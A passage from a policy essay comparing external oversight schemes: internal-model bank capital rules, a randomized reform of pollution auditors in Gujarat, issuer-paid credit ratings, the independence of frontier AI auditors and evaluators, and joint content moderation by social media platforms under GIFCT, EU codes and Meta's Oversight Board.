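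Banks did use internal models to set capital for some of the assets involved in the crisis. The 1996 rules covered securities that banks traded, including mortgage securities, and a VaR model based on several calm years would show little risk in them. Many of these securities also had top credit ratings from agencies that the issuers paid. Each of the five investment banks applied Basel II methods to its whole group, so they are the best American example of firms using models to set capital before the crisis.

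A second common claim is that the SEC's 2004 rule let those five banks borrow much more. The old rule supposedly limited a firm's debt to 15 times its capital, and by 2008 Bear Stearns had a leverage ratio of about 33 to 1. At that level, a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its shareholders' money.

The two ratios measure different things. The 15-to-1 limit compared the debts of the broker-dealer subsidiary with its net capital, whereas the 33-to-1 figure compares the assets of the entire group with its capital. The SEC Office of Inspector General explains that the old rule also let a broker-dealer choose a different test, which required net capital of at least 2% of certain amounts that its customers owed it. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the program, later said that the big firms had used this second test for years. If so, the 15-to-1 limit wasn't constraining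 their borrowing in 2004. Some of them had also been about as leveraged in the late 1990s, under the old rule.

The claim that the SEC removed a working limit on leverage is therefore probably wrong. But when the SEC became responsible for the whole group in 2004, it did not set a leverage limit for the group, although American bank regulators had one for banks. The inspector general recommended that the SEC reconsider this. A simple limit on leverage would have been useful because it doesn't depend on a model. Bear Stearns could have a Basel ratio above 10% with leverage of 33 to 1 only because the rules counted most of its assets at a small fraction of their value.

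Regulators were also under pressure to require less capital. According to the audit, a main concern in the securities industry before the mortgage crisis was that strict American requirements put its firms at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

### Limits on internal models since the crisis

Regulators have kept internal models but restricted them. Under the Basel III reforms that the Basel Committee completed in December 2017, a bank can't use a default probability below 0.05% for a company. The Committee also bars the advanced approach for some borrowers, including other banks and the largest companies, so the lender has to use the Committee's figure for the loss in a default. For an ordinary unsecured loan to a company, that figure is now 40%.

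These changes limit extreme estimates but do little about moderate ones. With the new 40% figure, the table in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* gives risk weights of 82.06% at a PD of 1% and 61.88% at 0.5%. The €100 million loan would need €6.56 million of capital at the higher estimate and €4.95 million at the lower one, so halving the estimate still reduces the required capital by about a quarter.

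The output floor has a larger effect. It stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard approach, which uses no internal models. If every loan at a bank were like the example and had a standard weight of 100%, the bank would need at least €5.80 million of capital for each €100 million of loans, so the lower estimate would save €0.76 million instead of €1.61 million. Reducing the estimate below roughly 0.7% would save nothing more.

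A floor can discourage safe lending, because a bank whose loans are safer than the floor assumes gets no credit for it and may decide to make riskier loans that pay more. Basel III includes a floor despite this drawback and adds a minimum leverage ratio, which ignores risk altogether. A bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures. This allows leverage of about 33 to 1, almost exactly Bear Stearns's ratio, so the international minimum alone would hardly have restrained that bank. American regulators require somewhat more of their largest banks.

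Before the 2017 reforms, Behn and colleagues criticized Basel III for still relying on models and for adding complexity. They argued that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. The output floor and the leverage ratio are steps in that direction. But the Basel Committee's main loan formula still relies on estimates that banks supply, so a bank above the floor still has the same incentive to understate its risk.

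In the United States, a 2010 law already has a stricter effect than the output floor, because large banks must meet the standard requirement in full even if their models produce a lower one. The details of the American rules are still changing. On 19 March 2026 federal agencies proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to lawyers from Simpson Thacher writing on a Columbia Law School blog.

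The European Union is phasing in the output floor, which began at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. Until the end of 2032, the EU also lets banks count a loan to an unrated company at 65% instead of 100% when they calculate the floor, if the bank's own model estimates the borrower's default probability at 0.5% or less.

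## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Regulators that distrust a company's figures often want an outside auditor to check them, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A randomized trial in India found that auditors hired this way often passed factories that broke pollution limits. When researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and supervised, false passes fell by about 80%. One credit rating agency also gave higher ratings after it began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated. The six signatories of the White House accord are now choosing their own auditors, and the accord doesn't say who qualifies.

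### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Factories originally chose and paid their own auditors, with some safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no factory could keep an auditor for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

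*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the Board to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a reform with four parts, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

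1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks (back-checks).
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

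Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table gives approximate shares for all pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
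| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors under the old system seem to have invented many of their numbers. They reported airborne particulate levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Back-checks found only 19% of factories in that range. Some false reporting continued after the reform, since auditors still placed 39% of the reformed group in that range, while back-checks found 14%.

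About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants, but the study's separate estimate for air was small and not statistically significant. The 0.21 estimate also depends a good deal on a few very dirty factories under the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they had reasons to think those readings were real.

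Accurate audits reduced pollution among the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the Board punished factories, which gave the worst polluters the most reason to fear the results. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases when pollution exceeded the limit by less than half.

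### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much difference it made to take the choice of auditor, or the payment, away from the factory. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor that still needed factories to hire it would gain from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money and still invent readings.

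The bonuses are a partial exception, because they started a year after the rest. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply in the reformed group but not in the other. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, though something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

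The improvement did not occur simply because the firms that joined the new system were more honest. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and these firms reported more violations at the factories in the reform than at the others.

Gujarat later adopted much of the reform across the state. In 2012 the Board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that helped pay for the trial. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor an official can pick one. Unlike in the version the researchers tested, the factories pay the fixed fee themselves. The reform may still keep the most important protection, because a factory that can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee has little power over the report.

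### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. So for four years, two agencies with different customers rated the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, and afterwards they rose to match. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which by their estimate saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better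 rating. A general change in S&P's method would probably have affected the other bonds too.

The comparison doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, since investors have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean toward the view that suits a client's investments, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Changing who pays may therefore replace one bias with another. Assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work would help reduce both biases.

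The stakes were higher before 2008, when agencies rated complex securities built from thousands of mortgages. A few large banks arranged many of these deals, so an agency that disappointed one could lose a lot of business. Former Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the crisis that managers had encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share after the company went public. Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency, whose internal monitoring team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Overoptimism about house prices could also explain generous ratings, but it doesn't easily explain on its own why two teams at the same agency differed.

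The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends having issuers pay for credit ratings. It argues that these ratings give the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets. That default record shows only that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. If 10% of top-rated securities and 40% of low-rated ones defaulted, the order would be correct, but investors who thought a top rating meant almost no risk would still lose a lot of money.

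### The accord's undefined auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the accord's commitment to an outside audit with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. The other might agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks, and customers could mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work.

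A second auditor also argues, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors that undercut them. Both critics have a commercial interest in this. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and rules on qualifications could bring it customers and keep cheaper firms out. But the danger of undercutting is real, because careless auditors in Gujarat pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly.

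Many organizations that have tested frontier models are nonprofits. They may not depend on developers' fees, but they have donors, and their staff may want to work for a developer later. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes such ties among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also faced attacks over their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

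*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in the Forum's published rules on independence. The employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access to the developer's next model if it writes a harsh report. This problem is the most serious, because it gives a developer much the same power over an unpaid evaluator as a factory in Gujarat had over the auditor it paid. These gaps don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

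Government testing isn't automatically neutral either. The Commerce Department's testing office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

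Several lawmakers want government to license the auditors and let developers hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire independent verification organizations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organizations. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability. A similar bill in California failed this year.

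*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the approach makes the developer, the tester and the standard-setter three separate entities. But the developer would still typically choose and pay the tester, an objection the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, makes in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A tester that depends on developers for work has a financial reason to be lenient.

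In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic rely on government to counter that incentive. Under their plan, first published in 2019, government would set the results it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving those results, and companies would have to buy the services of one. The government would license these regulators and audit them against the required results. This would leave decisions about values to elected governments and technical methods to specialists. Anthropic, Clark's employer, would presumably be one of the companies buying the service.

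Auditors in Gujarat had licenses and could lose them, but this did little good until someone regularly repeated their measurements. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, government audits would have to provide the same check. That seems feasible for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare one regulator's record with another's. It would be much harder for AI catastrophes, which are too rare for such comparisons.

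The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger can lose its own money, whereas a lenient auditor may lose nothing. The institute also argues that an insurer may invest in safety that its customers neglect. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbors' houses, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole street. An insurer of several AI developers might similarly gain from preventing an accident at one that would lead to claims against the others.

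The main difficulty is that insurers don't yet have the reliable information about AI risks that they would need. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers can't see how their customers govern AI systems or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify customers' security. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably need auditors as well, but the insurer could choose them and would want accurate audits.

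Insurance also works less well for the largest disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. A government could require more coverage, but insurers might not be willing to sell it.

### Levels of assurance

An audit's value also depends on how much the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and their judgments are mostly limited to a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the developer's word and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth level, they could rule out significant deception by the developer.

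Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend that the leading developers soon aim for the second level, which requires more access to confidential information. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Even the audits they recommend now could therefore miss a determined deception. Audit findings may also go out of date within days or weeks as a system changes, so auditors would need to keep monitoring it.

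To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. The board can investigate and fine the auditors of listed companies, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

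Some of these authors also have an interest in the result, including employees of the AI Underwriting Company, the testing company UL Solutions and several organizations that evaluate models. An author's name on the paper doesn't imply agreement with all of it. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, has received money from the AI Underwriting Company, Fathom, and current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026).

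The paper calls for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on developers. Gujarat's reform is an obvious model, but it would need changes. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need that kind of preparation. Rechecks would also be harder. A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, but it has no instrument to measure whether a company's safety controls are good enough.

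An accurate audit would also need to carry consequences. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the Board could cut off their electricity, but the accord has no penalty for a developer that ignores its auditor.

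## Can companies jointly police content? Social media platforms

Social media platforms are probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. Google and Meta, which signed the White House accord, have spent about a decade making joint promises about harmful posts and videos. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, withdrew Twitter from one of these promises in 2023. Platforms also change their products as quickly as AI developers do, and they lack agreed tests for many of the harms they might cause. They have kept cooperating against terrorist material and images of child abuse, but several have scaled back or abandoned their promises about disinformation, which is usually legal and hard to define.

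The table compares four arrangements. Two are EU codes that now fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list of terrorist content | Member companies agree what belongs on the list; each decides what to remove | Mostly the members | No fine |
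| EU hate speech code | National laws say what is illegal; companies promised to review reports quickly | Civil-society groups, plus auditors for the largest platforms since 2025 | Bad publicity; since 2025 it can also count against a large platform under the DSA |
| EU disinformation code | Each company picks from a menu of commitments | The companies' own reports, plus auditors since July 2025 | The same; a company can also withdraw |
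| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | The Board, in the cases it selects | Meta has promised to obey rulings on individual posts but can reject wider recommendations |

### A shared list of terrorist content

Facebook and three other companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a database of hashes, short digital fingerprints that software calculates from an image or video. When a member's reviewers find a video that fits the forum's criteria, the company adds the video's hash and a label to the database. Other members compare the hashes of their users' uploads with those in the database, so companies don't need to send one another the video itself. When a company finds a match, it decides under its own rules whether to remove the post.

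An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Suppose each hash has 256 binary digits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about 128 digits, while those of a picture and its compressed copy might differ in ten. A company could treat 31 or fewer differences as a match. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. The method only finds copies of pictures a person has already judged, and a picture has the same hash whether a recruiter or a journalist posts it.

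Outsiders can verify little of this. GIFCT (2025) publishes a yearly report on what the database contains and how members classify it, but a hash doesn't reveal the original picture. Even with the full list, a researcher couldn't tell whether an entry came from an execution video or a news report about one. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the terrorism research consortium START helped GIFCT write recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025. GIFCT (2024) had described workshops to get more members to label entries and give feedback on them, so presumably many were not.

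Critics object that a shared list spreads errors. The best example comes from Meta's internal list, which works similarly. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and Meta's systems then automatically removed it no matter who posted it. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that such mistakes can affect thousands or even millions of posts. At the Board's urging, Meta set up a team to manage the list and a way to detect sudden spikes in wrongful matches.

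A list shared between companies could make this worse. If one platform wrongly removes a lawful video, its owner can usually post it on another, and the different outcome may alert someone to the mistake. If both platforms rely on the same entry, the owner may be unable to post it on either. GIFCT reduces the danger by leaving the final decision to each company, but a company that uses the list to save its reviewers' time has little reason to check every match. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because they would need to see the original images to count the errors.

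The forum also helps members respond when content from an attack spreads online, such as a gunman's video of a shooting. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the forum activated this response process 14 times that year. Companies were therefore still using the forum eight years after they founded it, but the number of activations doesn't measure how many copies of a video they stopped.

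### Testing the hate speech code

The EU's code on illegal hate speech gave outsiders more to measure. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of such content within 24 hours and remove whatever was illegal. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission tested them. For about six weeks, usually once a year, civil-society groups reported posts they considered illegal under national law. They first posed as ordinary users and, if a company ignored a report, sent it again through a channel reserved for trusted organizations. They recorded the companies' responses and passed the data to the Commission.

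The table shows results from five of the seven rounds held under the original code. The 2016 figures come from EUbusiness, the 2018 figures from Wahl's *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive* (2018), and the rest from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
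|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| January 2018 | Over 81% | 70% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

Platforms clearly improved at first, mostly in the second half of 2017. In May of that year, Facebook still assessed only 57.9% of reports within 24 hours, and Twitter 39%, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. The code had no penalties, but the Commission published each company's results, and a company with poor results could expect calls for a law. Responsible Care put no such public pressure on individual companies.

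The averages understate the later decline. The removal rate rose slightly in 2022 only because YouTube went from removing 58.8% of reported content to 90.4%, while every other large platform in the test removed less than before. If YouTube had stayed at its 2021 rate, the overall figure would have been about 60%. The decline also began before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so the change of owner can't explain it. One group of testers thought pandemic misinformation had distracted the platforms. The companies still met their target, because it covered only "most" reports, which means only half.

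A higher removal rate isn't always better, since the testers could be wrong about what was illegal. Facebook disagreed with them on 15.5% of the reports it received in 2022. The gap between trusted and ordinary users is easier to interpret. In 2022, platforms removed content 25.4 percentage points more often when a report came through a trusted channel, up from 13.5 points a year earlier. This may be partly because specialists send better reports. But the testers often used the trusted channel to repeat reports they had already made as ordinary users, so the company sometimes gave a different answer about the same post.

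The companies also knew roughly when each test would happen. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the testing period, one participant told Michalon. A Commission official doubted that this knowledge affected the results. Civil-society groups therefore ran their own unannounced rounds, similar to the surprise back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. Platforms mostly did worse in these rounds. In one, companies assessed 98% of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania. The samples were small, at 48 to 122 reports per country, and the testers campaign against hate speech. But continuous monitoring in 2023 and 2024 used at least 1,700 reports per platform, and most companies still fell well short of their promises.

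A revised code came under the DSA in January 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says that the platforms tested in late 2025 kept their promise to review most reports within 24 hours. But *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), by INACH, the network that coordinated the testers, says that Instagram assessed 82.2% of reports within 24 hours, X 55% and YouTube only 19.9%. For 74% of the reports to YouTube, the testers received no sign of an assessment. Some of the difference may come from what the Commission and INACH each counted. According to the Commission, every platform tested except X classified a significant share of the reports as disputed or mistaken, often because the testers had used the wrong channel. If a company can exclude reports it disputes, whether it passes may depend on its own objections.

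### The disinformation code

Companies had even more freedom under the EU's disinformation code. The first version, from 2018, relied on self-reports. In 2020, the Commission concluded that the code lacked common definitions and measures of success, so no one could properly compare companies' efforts. A stronger version in 2022 set out 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and added twice-yearly reports against set indicators, but each company still chose which measures to accept.

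Twitter left the code in 2023, after Musk bought the company. It faced no penalty, because the code lets any signatory withdraw, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). The DSA still applied to Twitter, but it doesn't contain everything in the code. For example, it doesn't require platforms to work with fact-checkers.

The other large companies stayed but promised less. In 2024 the Commission began turning the code into a formal code of conduct under the DSA. Under the new status, independent auditors would check the largest platforms every year, and platforms would have a month to respond to any problems the auditors raised. In January 2025 the companies formally requested the change and submitted new lists of the measures they would take. The Commission endorsed the request, and the change took effect on 1 July. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing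 out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these lists with those of 2022. The average service accepted 59% of the available measures in 2022 and 40% in 2025. Support for fact-checking fell by 64%.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 |
| Bing Search (Microsoft) | 75 | 33 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 |
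| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 |

Politics and the new audits could both explain the cuts. The Commission published the lists two days after Donald Trump returned to office, and American conservatives had long objected to fact-checking. But Meta cut much less than Microsoft, even though Meta's chief executive had just publicly moved toward Trump's position and Microsoft had not. Microsoft's LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping some measures, saying that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to check. The audits therefore probably mattered at least as much as the election. Lenox's point that a company facing a penalty can leave a voluntary program seems to apply to individual promises too.

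Some of the stated reasons were weak. LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks, although its own assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high. TikTok agreed to keep some fact-checking measures only if similar platforms did the same. This condition is sensible for a company that doesn't want to pay for something its competitors avoid, but it means one large platform's exit could lead others to leave.

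The code still has some value. Its reports have been the only source of figures on how many researchers asked platforms for data and how many of them the platforms refused. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network says the code remains fit for purpose, but complains that some platforms ignored their promises for years and are now dropping them while still calling themselves signatories. Fact-checkers have a financial interest here, since platforms pay some of them, but the companies' own lists support the second half of the complaint.

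### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when the company was under heavy criticism over privacy, elections and violence in Myanmar. The Board, a panel of outside experts, reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It took its first cases in October 2020. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. In September 2026, for example, the Board ordered Meta to take down a fake video of a British politician (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must reply to these recommendations within 60 days but doesn't have to adopt them.

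The Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. That figure counts minor and major recommendations equally, but some recommendations had measurable effects. After Meta agreed to let Iranian protesters post a slogan meaning "down with Khamenei", posts containing it rose by 29% on the accounts that the Board tracked. Meta also cut review times by 96% for most posts from high-profile users. The Board examined Meta's special treatment of those users only after a whistleblower revealed it.

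The Board decides very few cases compared with the number of complaints. *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an essay from the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that the Board published more than 200 decisions in five years. In February 2024 alone, Meta received over 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules, or about 35,000 for each of the Board's published decisions. The Board can therefore correct Meta's mistakes only by getting the company to change its rules and software, which is the part of the Board's work that Meta can refuse.

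Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trust protects the Board better than a yearly contract protects an auditor, but it doesn't guarantee future payments. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters, less than half its earlier annual commitment. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut its funding significantly that year and told members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028.

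The Board also depends on Meta for information and says it never gets as much access as it would like. It asked Meta to publish the data Meta uses to measure how accurately it enforces its rules on violence, but Meta has not done so. The Board hoped other platforms would join it or set up similar bodies, but none has.

### What changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States. *Something Old, Something New* notes that Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules while Europe was strengthening its code. The Oversight Board could not have stopped either change, because its binding power covers single posts, not the rules behind them. Meta kept more of its commitments in Europe, where the disinformation code was about to become part of the DSA and come under a regulator's scrutiny. It kept most of those on fact-checking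 there, but said it would continue to review them.

The new rules' effect on hate speech is harder to determine. According to INACH's *2024 Monitoring Report*, Facebook removed 71.7% of the posts that expert groups reported through trusted channels, and Instagram removed 68.2%. By late 2025 the figures were 35.5% and 17.4%. Looser rules might explain the drop, but more LGBTQ+ organizations took part in the 2025 test, and the groups may have reported different kinds of post. The Commission also warns against comparing that test with earlier ones. INACH wrote that removals through trusted channels had improved considerably, but its own figures for Facebook and Instagram fell.

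Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) looks more reassuring. It says that the share of views going to harmful content stayed about the same in most categories. But Meta counts content as harmful only if it breaks the current rules. If Meta stops banning an insult, posts containing it disappear from these statistics even if people see them just as often.

Relaxing the rules did not end wrongful removals either. Meta had promised "more speech and fewer mistakes", in the words of the Oversight Board (2026). In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta had taken down accounts belonging to the No Kings protest movement before the US midterm elections and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to publish figures showing how well its election work performed. Four years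 later, it still had no such figures.

The European Commission had more success with a narrower demand. On 3 December 2026 it secured legally binding commitments from Meta to make illegal content easier to report and give users more ways to challenge its decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). Civil-society groups had complained about reporting tools for years. In 2025 a Slovak group, digiQ, found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content that ordinary users reported, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. The commitments may not improve Meta's service, but because they are legally binding, Meta can't drop them as easily as it dropped its American fact-checkers.

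### Private rules and state censorship

The main defense of private bodies is that they keep governments from deciding what people may say. In the United States, the Constitution bars the government from banning most offensive or false speech, but a company can refuse to publish it. Defenders of the EU's hate speech code made a similar argument. A guide published by EUbusiness stresses that the code was voluntary, gave governments no right to take down content and covered only speech that was already illegal.

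A private body can also expose government pressure on platforms. The Oversight Board found that London's Metropolitan Police had prompted Meta to remove drill music, a style of rap, and that Meta had made mistakes in enforcing its rules. A state regulator might have been less willing to investigate the police. After another case, Meta agreed to tell users when it removes their posts at a government's request, unless the law forbids telling them.

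Republicans in Congress think the codes were a form of censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) calls them "allegedly voluntary" and accuses the Commission of using them to suppress lawful opinions. It cites a handbook for content moderators from the Commission-run EU Internet Forum, which listed "populist rhetoric" and "political satire" as types of borderline content. The committee is partisan, and listing satire as borderline is not the same as ordering a company to remove it. But the committee is right to question the word "voluntary", because the Commission promoted the hate speech code, designed the test and can now count a breach against a platform it can fine. Michalon calls the arrangement co-regulation for much the same reason.

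These schemes show a tradeoff between outside scrutiny and independence from government. The hate speech code produced useful evidence because a public authority arranged the tests and published the results. That involvement also weakens the claim that the code kept the state out. GIFCT is more independent of governments, but outsiders have little way to find out whether it removes lawful speech.

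### Narrow harms and disputed ones

Companies have cooperated most steadily where they agree on what to look for. Almost every country bans images of child sexual abuse, and a trained reviewer can usually recognize one without knowing who posted it or why. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* says the charity added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list that year. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, helps companies exchange hashes and keywords. Terrorist content is harder to define, but few people defend a recruitment video, and GIFCT has lasted through several changes in politics and ownership.

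Hate speech falls in between. EU countries ban public incitement to violence or hatred, so the code's testers could at least refer to a law, though companies often disagreed with them about particular posts. Disinformation has no comparable legal standard, because most false statements are legal and people dispute which ones are false. X left the disinformation code but remains in the hate speech code. In January 2025 other companies were cutting their fact-checking commitments while asking to bring the hate speech code under the DSA, which Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls paradoxical. This is less paradoxical if companies object less to audits when a law defines what auditors should look for.

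An agreed definition is only one possible explanation, because the law or the companies' own interests also favored action on the narrow harms. US law requires companies to report child abuse images that they find, and advertisers don't want their ads beside a video of an execution. Disinformation, however, can attract an audience, and removing it can anger a president. Four arrangements are too few to separate the effect of an agreed definition from the effects of law and self-interest.

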